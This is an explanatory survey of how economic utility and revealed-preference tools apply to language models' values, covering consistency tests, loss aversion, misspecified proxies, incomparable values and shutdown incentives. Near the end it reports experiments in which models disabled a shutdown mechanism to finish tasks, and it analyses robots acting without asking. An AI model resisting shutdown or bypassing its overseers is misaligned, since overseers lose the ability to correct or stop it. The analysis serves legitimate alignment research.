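Economists can test whether any utility function fits someone's choices without first assuming a formula for it. A person who picks combination A when they could have afforded B reveals a preference for A over B, and the preference is strict if B would have cost less than A. Under the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), if a chain of such choices leads from A to B, no choice may reveal a strict preference for B over A.

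Suppose a shopper has $10 a day. On Monday bread costs $1 a slice and milk $2 a glass, and the shopper buys two slices and four glasses. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys four slices and two glasses. Tuesday's combination would have cost $8 on Monday, so Monday's choice reveals a strict preference for Monday's combination. Monday's combination would also have cost $8 on Tuesday, so Tuesday's choice reveals the opposite preference. Together, the two choices violate GARP.

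*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) adapts the axiom to survey answers and relaxes it by shrinking each budget before checking for contradictions. The shopper's contradiction disappears when the budgets shrink to 80% of their original size, so this shopper is closer to consistent than one whose budgets must shrink to 50%.

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT make budget decisions about risk, time, sharing with others, and food. Its choices were largely consistent in all four areas, and more consistent than those of human participants. The results depended on how the prompt described the choice, but changed little with the demographic details in the prompt.

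*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version of the risk task in which a model divides 100 points between two accounts with different exchange rates. Only one account pays out, and each is equally likely. The model repeats this for 25 rounds with different rates.

Consistent choices in such a task don't imply a preference for balanced allocations. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of budget choices satisfies the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) exactly when some concave utility function could explain them. Linear functions count as concave, so a model that puts everything into the account with the better rate passes the test. A model that always puts 50 points into each account also passes.

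A model's response to the exchange rates is more informative. If one account pays 1.5 per point and the other pays 1, a model with linear utility puts all 100 points into the first. A model with square-root utility puts in 60, and one with logarithmic utility puts in 50. Chen and colleagues estimated preference parameters of this kind and found that GPT's differed slightly from people's and varied less.

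One caveat in the survey is that results depend on the prompt, the model and its version, and the area of choice. Another is that the theory assumes one person choosing from explicit budgets, so researchers have to decide what counts as the budget and what counts as the chosen combination when a model produces text.

More recent work examines the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) defines a model's preferences between options A and B as complete only if the model assigns no probability to any answer other than "A" or "B". By this definition, a model that assigns 10% to some other reply has incomplete preferences, even if that reply is a sensible refusal to compare the two.

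### Implied exchange rates

If a model's choices fit a utility function, that function implies exchange rates, such as how many lives in one group the model treats as equal to one life in another. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, computes utilities from models' preferences and uses those utilities to derive exchange rates. It concludes that language models have coherent value systems that do more than repeat biases in their training data.

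When utility is curved, a single exchange rate can't summarise a trade-off. Suppose a model's choices imply a utility of 1.5 × ln n for saving n people in group A and ln n for saving n people in group B. Saving one person in A is equivalent to saving one in B, but saving 10 in A is equivalent to saving about 32 in B, and saving 100 in A to saving 1,000 in B. Anyone reporting an exchange rate therefore has to state the numbers of people involved.

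A large exchange rate can also come from a weak preference. Suppose the utility of n people is a × ln n for group B and a × ln n + 0.2 for group A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the model picks group A only 55% of the time when the numbers are equal. One person in A is equivalent to e^(0.2/a) people in B, which is 1.2 people if a is 1 and 7.4 if a is 0.1, although the model's preference for A at equal numbers is the same in both cases.

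When a is 0.1, a model hardly responds to the number of people saved. Within a single group, it would choose to save two people over one only 52% of the time, compared with 67% when a is 1. A rate of 7.4 to 1 might therefore reflect near-indifference to how many people are saved, with only a slight bias between groups. Separately measuring how strongly the model prefers saving more people within each group would distinguish this from a strong bias.

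Order effects can make a model look indifferent between options. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, and researchers average over both orders, the two options in every pair look equally good. The estimated trade-off rate then depends on any small differences that remain. The answers are also hypothetical, so even a stable rate may not predict what a model would do if it controlled an ambulance service.

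### Loss aversion

In people, the loss-aversion multiplier averages about 2. Recent results mostly suggest that language models don't show a similar multiplier, even though they are trained on human writing.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that models' choices are approximately loss-neutral, even though their ratings of gains and losses are asymmetric. A researcher who relied on the ratings alone would expect caution that doesn't appear in the choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models even chances of a gain or a loss, and found a loss-aversion multiplier of about 1 for versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering. A model with a multiplier of 1 can still be risk-averse, because the curvature of the value function is a separate parameter.

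*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) found multipliers above 1 for some models and below 1 for others. Overall, prospect theory described larger models better than smaller ones, but some models' choices didn't fit its assumptions at all.

*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) asks ChatGPT and Qwen to accept or reject lotteries with a fixed gain of $6 and a varying loss. If a model accepts a possible loss of $4 but rejects $5, its loss aversion is estimated as the average of 6/4 and 6/5, or 1.35. Before the model chooses, the researchers describe an experiment associated with either loss aversion or gain seeking, to see whether the description changes how many lotteries it accepts.

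Gambles that contain only losses can't be used to estimate the loss-aversion multiplier on its own. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 among others, explains that such gambles identify only the product of that multiplier and decisiveness, the parameter for how reliably a model picks the option it values more.

Even with mixed gambles, the estimated loss-aversion multiplier can depend on the unit of money when researchers fit separate exponents for gains and losses. If the exponents are 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses, and the multiplier is 1 when amounts are in dollars, the same choices give a multiplier of 0.63 when amounts are in cents. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* uses separate exponents to compare all models in its first study, but it also fits a single exponent for selected models, which avoids the problem.

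*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) proposes that models acquire human biases through language. It tests this by giving five models the same kind of decision both in realistic scenarios and as bare mathematical expressions, and concludes that the wording of a scenario affects how willing a model is to take risks. A result from abstract lotteries may therefore not apply to a model that manages someone's savings.

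Some developers train reward models on comparisons of answers made by language models instead of people. If the judging model is loss-neutral, it will tend to accept an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, which many people would refuse, and the reward model will learn to treat losses the same way.

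## Where the comparison between values and goods fails

Consumer theory starts from a known list of goods and usually assumes that a person would trade some of any good for enough of another. A designer who applies the theory to human values has to write the list, and may find that people refuse some of the trades. The theory also describes one person's choices, while an AI system's actions usually affect many people.

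### Values missing from the utility function

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model what happens when the list is incomplete. A person's true utility rises with each of several attributes of the world, but a shared limit on resources prevents them all from rising forever. The designer gives the agent a proxy utility function that includes only some of these attributes. The agent then changes the world step by step, within that limit, until proxy utility is as high as it can go.

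Their example is a system that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four scores. The squares of the scores can add up to at most 100, so each additional point of an attribute takes more resources than the last. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. If the agent takes resources equally from diversity and well-being, true utility first climbs to 20, when all four scores are 5. The proxy is still rising, so the agent continues. It ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement, zero for the other two, and a true utility of 14.1.

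Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy is at its minimum in that state. If one were above its minimum, the agent could convert a little of it into an attribute the proxy includes and raise the proxy's value.

The minimum may be tolerable, so this result alone doesn't imply a disaster. Their main theorem gives the condition for one. Roughly, if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad, then maximising an incomplete proxy eventually lowers true utility below any given level, provided that an attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough. This holds for any method of optimisation and any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it includes. Without the condition, the result doesn't hold for some incomplete proxies.

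Diminishing returns in people's true values help create the problem. The condition holds, for example, under three assumptions: utility and resource use are both sums over the attributes, each further unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resources falls towards zero as the attribute grows. The agent then gives up more and more of what people lack to get more of what they already have plenty of.

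Making the proxy concave as well doesn't protect an attribute that the proxy leaves out. Suppose a developer has 12 units of effort to divide among helpfulness (h), accuracy (a) and privacy (p), and true utility is ln(1 + h) + ln(1 + a) + ln(1 + p). The table compares the results of maximising different objectives.

| Objective | Helpfulness | Accuracy | Privacy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
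| None (starting point) | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4.72 |
| h + 0.9a | 12 | 0 | 0 | 2.56 |
| ln(1 + h) + ln(1 + a) | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3.89 |
| All three logarithms | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.83 |

The concave proxy balances helpfulness and accuracy but leaves nothing for privacy, which it does not measure. The agent moves the last unit out of privacy to gain only 0.15 on the proxy, even though people lose 0.69 in privacy.

Diminishing returns can help when combined with a penalty for changing things. If each unit moved subtracts 0.2, the concave agent stops at four units each of helpfulness and accuracy, while the linear agent still takes everything from privacy. With a penalty of 0.1, the concave agent takes everything too. A proxy with targets falls outside the theorem, which assumes that more is always better. If the targets were four units each for helpfulness and accuracy, the agent would have four units left over.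 But it would have no reason to leave them in privacy, and it might use them to make meeting its targets more certain.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose, as one remedy, making the agent hold every unnamed attribute at its current level. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then also a gain in true utility. In the example, an agent that can't change privacy would stay at the starting point, which is better than the result of either proxy. They acknowledge that it is hard to keep an agent from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

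Another remedy is for a person to update the proxy regularly. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because an agent might destroy a huge amount of something the proxy omits for a tiny gain, and the only safe response would be to switch it off immediately. The researchers therefore assume that the agent wastes nothing. The person can then name the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources, and change the list as the world changes. This raises true utility if the agent works slowly enough for the person to react and doesn't interfere with the updates.

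With concave utility and suitable resource limits, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. At each step, the person names only the attributes with the highest and lowest marginal utility per unit of resources, and the agent holds the rest fixed. In the example, the first step could even out helpfulness and privacy at 4.5 each, and the next could even out helpfulness and accuracy at 3.75 each. Further steps approach four units of each attribute. The person never has to write down a complete utility function but must notice how much each attribute matters at the time, including attributes nobody has thought to measure.

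### Goodhart's law and many measures

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. One hope is that this effect is weaker when an agent balances many objectives, because it has less reason to push any single measure to an extreme.

Suppose the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and a rating adds a random error with the same variance. An answer rated 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point above average in quality. If the 2-point score is instead the average of four ratings with independent errors, the expected figure is 1.6 points. If all four raters make the same mistake, such as trusting a confident tone, it stays at 1.

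More measures also reduce the number of omissions. With ten attributes, 40 units to divide and true utility equal to the sum of ln(1 + x) over the attributes, a concave proxy that names two attributes gives a true utility of 6.1. Naming nine gives 15.3, and naming all ten gives 16.1. The loss from the last omission is small here because an attribute at zero adds nothing to the total but doesn't lower it. If the tenth attribute were breathable air, the other nine would not make up for its absence, and the theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell applies however many attributes the designer names, as long as one is missing.

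### Values without an exchange rate

Even a complete list of values may lack the exchange rates that an indifference curve requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls values such as liberty and equality incommensurable if they have no common measure, and calls options such as studying to become a lawyer or a philosopher incomparable if neither is at least as good as the other.

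Philosophers often argue for incomparability by imagining a small improvement. Suppose a student choosing between law and another career can't say that either is better. If the two were equally good, adding $500 to the lawyer's salary would make law the better choice. Many people would still be unable to choose, which suggests that the careers weren't equally good. Ruth Chang agrees that two options can be unequal without either being better, but she argues that they can still be comparable. They can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Others think that the student is simply unsure which career is better. On both Chang's view and the incomparability view, a utility function misdescribes the case, because it has to score one career higher or score them equally, and the slightest improvement to either would break a tie.

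The standard axioms of rationality in economics don't guarantee an exchange rate either. In *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler points out that they require people to rank all options consistently, but don't imply smooth indifference curves. He also rejects the claim that a rational person must be able to rank everything. In the introduction, he describes people as having a band of valuations instead of a single rate. For example, someone might demand $80 to accept one more day of smog a year, but pay only $20 for one day fewer. With a smooth curve, the two amounts would be nearly the same.

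Loss aversion predicts the same gap, but Mandler's explanation is that a person who can't rank two options has good reason to keep what they have, because arbitrary swaps could leave them with something they know to be worse. He accepts that people will give up a unit of one good for enough of another, but objects to assuming an exact rate. If a clean-up would cost someone $50 per day of smog removed, and their band runs from $20 to $80, a cost-benefit test gives no clear answer. Mandler says that economists in practice take the smallest valuation, which biases their advice against public goods such as clean air. A designer who reduces such a band to one weight also has to pick a point within it, and may do so without noticing.

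Tan and colleagues criticise reward functions on similar grounds, and suggest scoring each option with several numbers or with an interval. If one option scores between 4 and 7 and another between 5 and 6, the system leaves them unranked, but an option that scores between 8 and 9 ranks above both. They would limit learned reward functions to narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale.

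Most developers instead make labellers choose. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, examine what follows if the labellers can't compare the answers. They suppose that a person has two utility functions and, when forced to choose, weights them slightly differently each time. Suppose each weight is 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If one answer is better by 3 on the first scale and worse by 2 on the second, it is better by 0.5 on average, and the person picks it about 84% of the time. If it is better by 0.5 on both scales, the person always picks it. A reward model would infer a much smaller gap in the first case, although the average difference is the same.

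This apparent inconsistency affects whether a machine asks for permission. In the model, a robot can carry out a plan, do nothing, or let the person decide. Suppose the robot is certain its plan is worth 0.5 more than doing nothing, but expects the person to approve it only 84% of the time. Asking is worth 0.42, less than the 0.5 from acting directly, so the robot goes ahead without asking. Uncertainty about what the person wants can make asking worthwhile. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that relied on a single best estimate never asked.

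Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people answer that two options are incomparable, and giving the robot a separate score for each value. In their model, if the person is otherwise rational, no other action is better than asking the person. But asking may not be better than the other actions either. The model leaves the robot undecided when no option is better than all the others, so a designer still has to add a rule for those cases.

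Critics of incomplete preferences answer that an agent has to choose anyway, and that gaps in its ranking expose it to exploitation. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A but can't rank either against B. It might swap A+ for B and then B for A, ending with something worse than it started with. It can avoid this by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything worse.

A designer can also use the economic tools in a weaker form, by keeping a set of utility functions and having the agent act only on the rankings they all share. In the earlier Cobb-Douglas example, the more helpful but less safe response ranks first only if helpfulness has a weight above 0.63. If reasonable weights range from 0.5 to 0.7, the agent can leave the two responses unranked and ask. It can still choose a response scoring 5 on both helpfulness and safety over one scoring 4 on both, because the first ranks higher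 at every weight.

Even a precise exchange rate may not reflect what someone values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preference rankings mix values with impulse, addiction and social pressure, and omit the reasons for people's preferences. If someone repeatedly gives up an hour of sleep for an hour of scrolling, a utility function fitted to that behaviour will have the same rate between the two whether the person endorses the habit or is trying to break it. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which represent what people care about and why, but acknowledges that these models are still mostly theoretical.

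### Rights and prohibitions

Many people think that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve. A weighted sum can't represent this view, because it lets a large enough benefit outweigh any violation. Diminishing returns increase the benefit required, but a large enough benefit may still outweigh the violation.

A ceiling on the utility from helpfulness can stop an agent from trading a violation for more helpfulness when outcomes are certain. If helpfulness never adds more than 10 to utility and a violation subtracts 11, no amount of helpfulness justifies the violation. However, an action with a 1% chance of a violation has an expected penalty of only 0.11, so the agent will accept that chance for any gain in helpfulness that adds more than 0.11 to utility.

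Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that norms can't govern optimising systems, because norms require "categorical constraints rather than tradeable weights". If accuracy contributes 100 points to a reward, such a system will sacrifice it for 101 points of user satisfaction. Sarma explains both flattery in language models and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) this way. On this account, a jailbreak changes the context until complying scores higher than refusing. To follow norms, a system would need a mechanism outside the optimisation that stops it when it is about to cross a boundary.

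The argument assumes that maximising an objective determines everything the system does. A trained language model doesn't normally calculate its reward when it answers. It samples from probabilities that training has shaped, and it may have learned something other than maximising the reward. Sarma replies that picking a lower-scoring word by chance is different from stopping because an act is forbidden. That is true, but it doesn't rule out training a model that reliably stops.

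Sarma also rejects lexicographic ordering, which uses lower-ranked objectives only to break ties. According to Sarma, the point at which the agent turns to the second objective reveals the rate at which it would trade the first for the second. But if the agent does so only when options tie on the first objective, no gain in the second can make up for any loss in the first. If the ordering instead sets a minimum for the first objective, the agent trades away only what exceeds that minimum. Sarma also regards the need for an external safety filter as proof that the system itself can't follow norms. A developer who wants to block harmful outputs, and doesn't need the model to be accountable for them, can still use a filter.

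Designers can reply to the objection that a steep enough penalty approximates a prohibition. Suppose utility is h + ln(s − 3), where h is helpfulness and s is a safety score that must stay above 3. The marginal rate of substitution is one unit of helpfulness per unit of safety when s is 4, 10 when s is 3.1, and 100 when s is 3.01. As s approaches 3, utility falls without limit, so the agent may get very close to the boundary but won't deliberately reach it. A smooth curve can therefore enforce a limit, as long as the agent controls safety exactly. If every option has some chance of crossing the boundary, the agent can't rank them, as with logarithmic utility at zero. The designer then has to make the penalty finite, which means a large enough gain in helpfulness can outweigh it.

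Benavoli and colleagues work out how large a finite incentive must be to make a robot obey an instruction to shut down. They cite experiments in which language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Suppose a robot earns up to 10 points per task and a bonus of 55 for obeying. It will shut down if it has five tasks left, but may refuse if it has six. The bonus therefore has to grow with the number of tasks, which may have no limit. If the bonus is infinite instead, the robot can't tell a good way of doing its task from a bad one, because infinity plus 3 is the same as infinity plus 8.

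They recommend lexicographic utility instead, with obedience first and the task second. The robot prefers to shut down if the person tells it to and to keep running otherwise, so it has no reason to block a shutdown or cause one. Such preferences are non-Archimedean, meaning that no amount of the lower-ranked objective can outweigh any amount of the higher one, and they violate the continuity condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The researchers would build in the first layer and learn only the second from people. A robot trained on preference data that doesn't record the instruction would learn to favour whichever outcome people had chosen more often. Their model takes the instruction as given, so it doesn't cover a robot that tries to influence what the person says.

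Strict priority works poorly under uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues note that driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot with "do not kill" at the top of its list might refuse to drive at all. They think the shutdown rule avoids much of this problem because it is clear and its consequences are easier to manage. But they treat obedience as something the robot chooses, when a successful shutdown may also be uncertain. If one way of working gives a 99.9999% chance of a successful shutdown and another gives 99.99991%, strict priority makes the robot pick the second, however badly it then does the task.

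A designer can instead permit any action whose chance of a violation is below a threshold, such as one in a million. The robot can then drive, but after a million independent actions at that threshold, the chance of at least one violation is 63%. A limit on total risk over the robot's lifetime avoids this, but the designer then has to decide how the robot should divide that risk among its tasks.

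No penalty on deaths, however steep, can express the common view that one may not kill an innocent person to save two others. Killing one leaves one death and refusing leaves two, so an agent that minimises deaths kills. The designer can prevent this by penalising only the killings that the agent itself commits. But such an agent would still kill one person now to stop itself from killing two later. To rule that out too, the designer has to prohibit the act itself, regardless of how it affects the number of later killings.

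### Diminishing returns across people

The tenth life that a rescue team saves matters no less than the first, whereas a tenth loaf of bread is worth less than the first to someone who already has nine. A designer who uses diminishing returns therefore has to choose which quantity the curve applies to.

Suppose an agent scores ln(1 + n) for saving n people in a town and adds the scores of two towns. Saving three people in each town scores 2.77, while saving 11 in one town scores 2.48, so the agent chooses the even split and lets five more people die. If officials merge the towns, saving six scores 1.95 and saving 11 still scores 2.48, so the agent now saves the 11. Its decision depends on where the town boundary is, which has nothing to do with how much each person's life matters.

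The curve makes more sense when applied to the goods each person receives. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, can accept that each extra loaf of bread adds less to a person's well-being than the one before. They therefore favour splitting ten loaves evenly between two people with the same needs, without valuing equality for its own sake. They don't apply a second curve to total well-being, so saving ten people with similar prospects counts ten times as much as saving one.

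Prioritarians (the term comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit) apply a second curve to well-being itself, so they count the same gain as mattering more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Egalitarians care about how people's levels of well-being compare, and object to inequality itself. The table scores three outcomes for two people, using one simple formula for each view.

| Well-being of the two people | Utilitarian: total | Prioritarian: sum of square roots | Egalitarian: total minus twice the gap |
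|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 1 | 17 | 5 | −13 |
| 10 and 4 | 14 | 5.16 | 2 |
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 4.47 | 10 |

Each formula ranks a different outcome first. The egalitarian formula also gives 8 to an outcome in which both people have 4, so it ranks that outcome above 10 and 4 even though nobody gains. Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. Prioritarians avoid it because lowering anyone's well-being lowers the sum they use. Egalitarians can also avoid it by giving the gap a weight below 1, and many would say they value other things besides equality. The minimum, which some AI researchers use as an egalitarian objective, treats 10 and 4 as no better than 4 and 4.

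The three views differ most in how much they give people who benefit less from resources. Suppose one person's well-being is the square root of their number of loaves, and a disabled person gets half as much well-being from the same number. A utilitarian maximises total well-being by giving eight of ten loaves to the first person and two to the disabled person. The economist Amartya Sen objected to this kind of result in 1973. The prioritarian formula in the table gives the disabled person 3.9 loaves, and a more strongly curved one, which adds up −1/(well-being), gives them 6.1. An egalitarian who wants equal well-being gives them eight. Diminishing returns from bread are the same in every case, so the designer can't settle the division by measuring them more accurately.

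None of these views makes the tenth rescue less important than the first. A prioritarian's curve applies to each person's well-being separately, so ten people who are equally badly off have equal claims. The curve may favour a 20-year-old over an 80-year-old if the designer applies it to well-being over a whole life, because the younger person has had less well-being so far. All three formulas require a common scale of well-being, which people's choices don't provide.

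Tan and colleagues doubt that AI systems should maximise a combination of people's preferences. They propose that each system follow norms suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. An assistant that helps a hospital decide whom to treat first would then follow rules that patients and staff could accept, and prioritarian or egalitarian principles would shape the negotiation. But the rules must still determine how much longer one patient may wait so that a sicker one gets treatment sooner, and a curve is one way to specify that.
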